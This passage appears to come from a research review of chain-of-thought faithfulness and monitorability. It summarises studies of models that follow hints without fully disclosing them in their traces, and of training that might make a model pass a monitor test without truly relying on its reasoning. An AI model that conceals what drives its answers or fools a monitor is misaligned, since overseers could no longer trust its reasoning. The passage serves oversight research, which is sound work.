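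- **Mathematics without hints in training.** When tested with wrong hints, a model trained with CoT Gradient followed them about as often as an ordinarily trained one. But about 90% of its traces in those cases reflected the hint at least implicitly, while the ordinary model's traces did so less and less as training went on.

In the arithmetic setting, a trace counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hinted number, which could happen just because the trace stated the final answer. Jia and colleagues therefore also changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the trace. How the answer responds to these changes is better evidence of reliance than mentions are. After ordinary training, the answer responded more to the prompt. With three of their methods, it responded about equally to both or more to the trace.

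Their work also shows how reliance and disclosure can diverge. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Yet blocking access to the trace changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's. Jia and colleagues conclude that this test is an unreliable measure of faithfulness. But Qwen may have disclosed more while relying less on its trace, and comparing two models can't show which explanation is right.

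*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) instead proposes rewarding traces that are informative about the model's own output. This requires no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. The method improved monitoring in three models whose traces had become less monitorable, and in ordinary models it made the trace more relevant to the final answer. But a trace can be informative about an answer without affecting it, because the question influences both. For example, a trace that simply repeats the answer would be very informative. Testing reliance therefore still requires interventions.

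Any of these methods could produce a model that passes the test used in training without relying more on its trace in general. This may have happened in Mendi and Bent's experiment, which rewarded decisions that truncation would have changed but left the model no more sensitive to the content of its trace, as measured against filler. A fairer test uses interventions that were not used in training. For instance, a model trained with truncation could be tested with directed edits and paraphrases. If it had learned to use what its trace contains, directed edits should lead it to the predicted wrong answers more often than before training, while paraphrases should change its answers no more than before.
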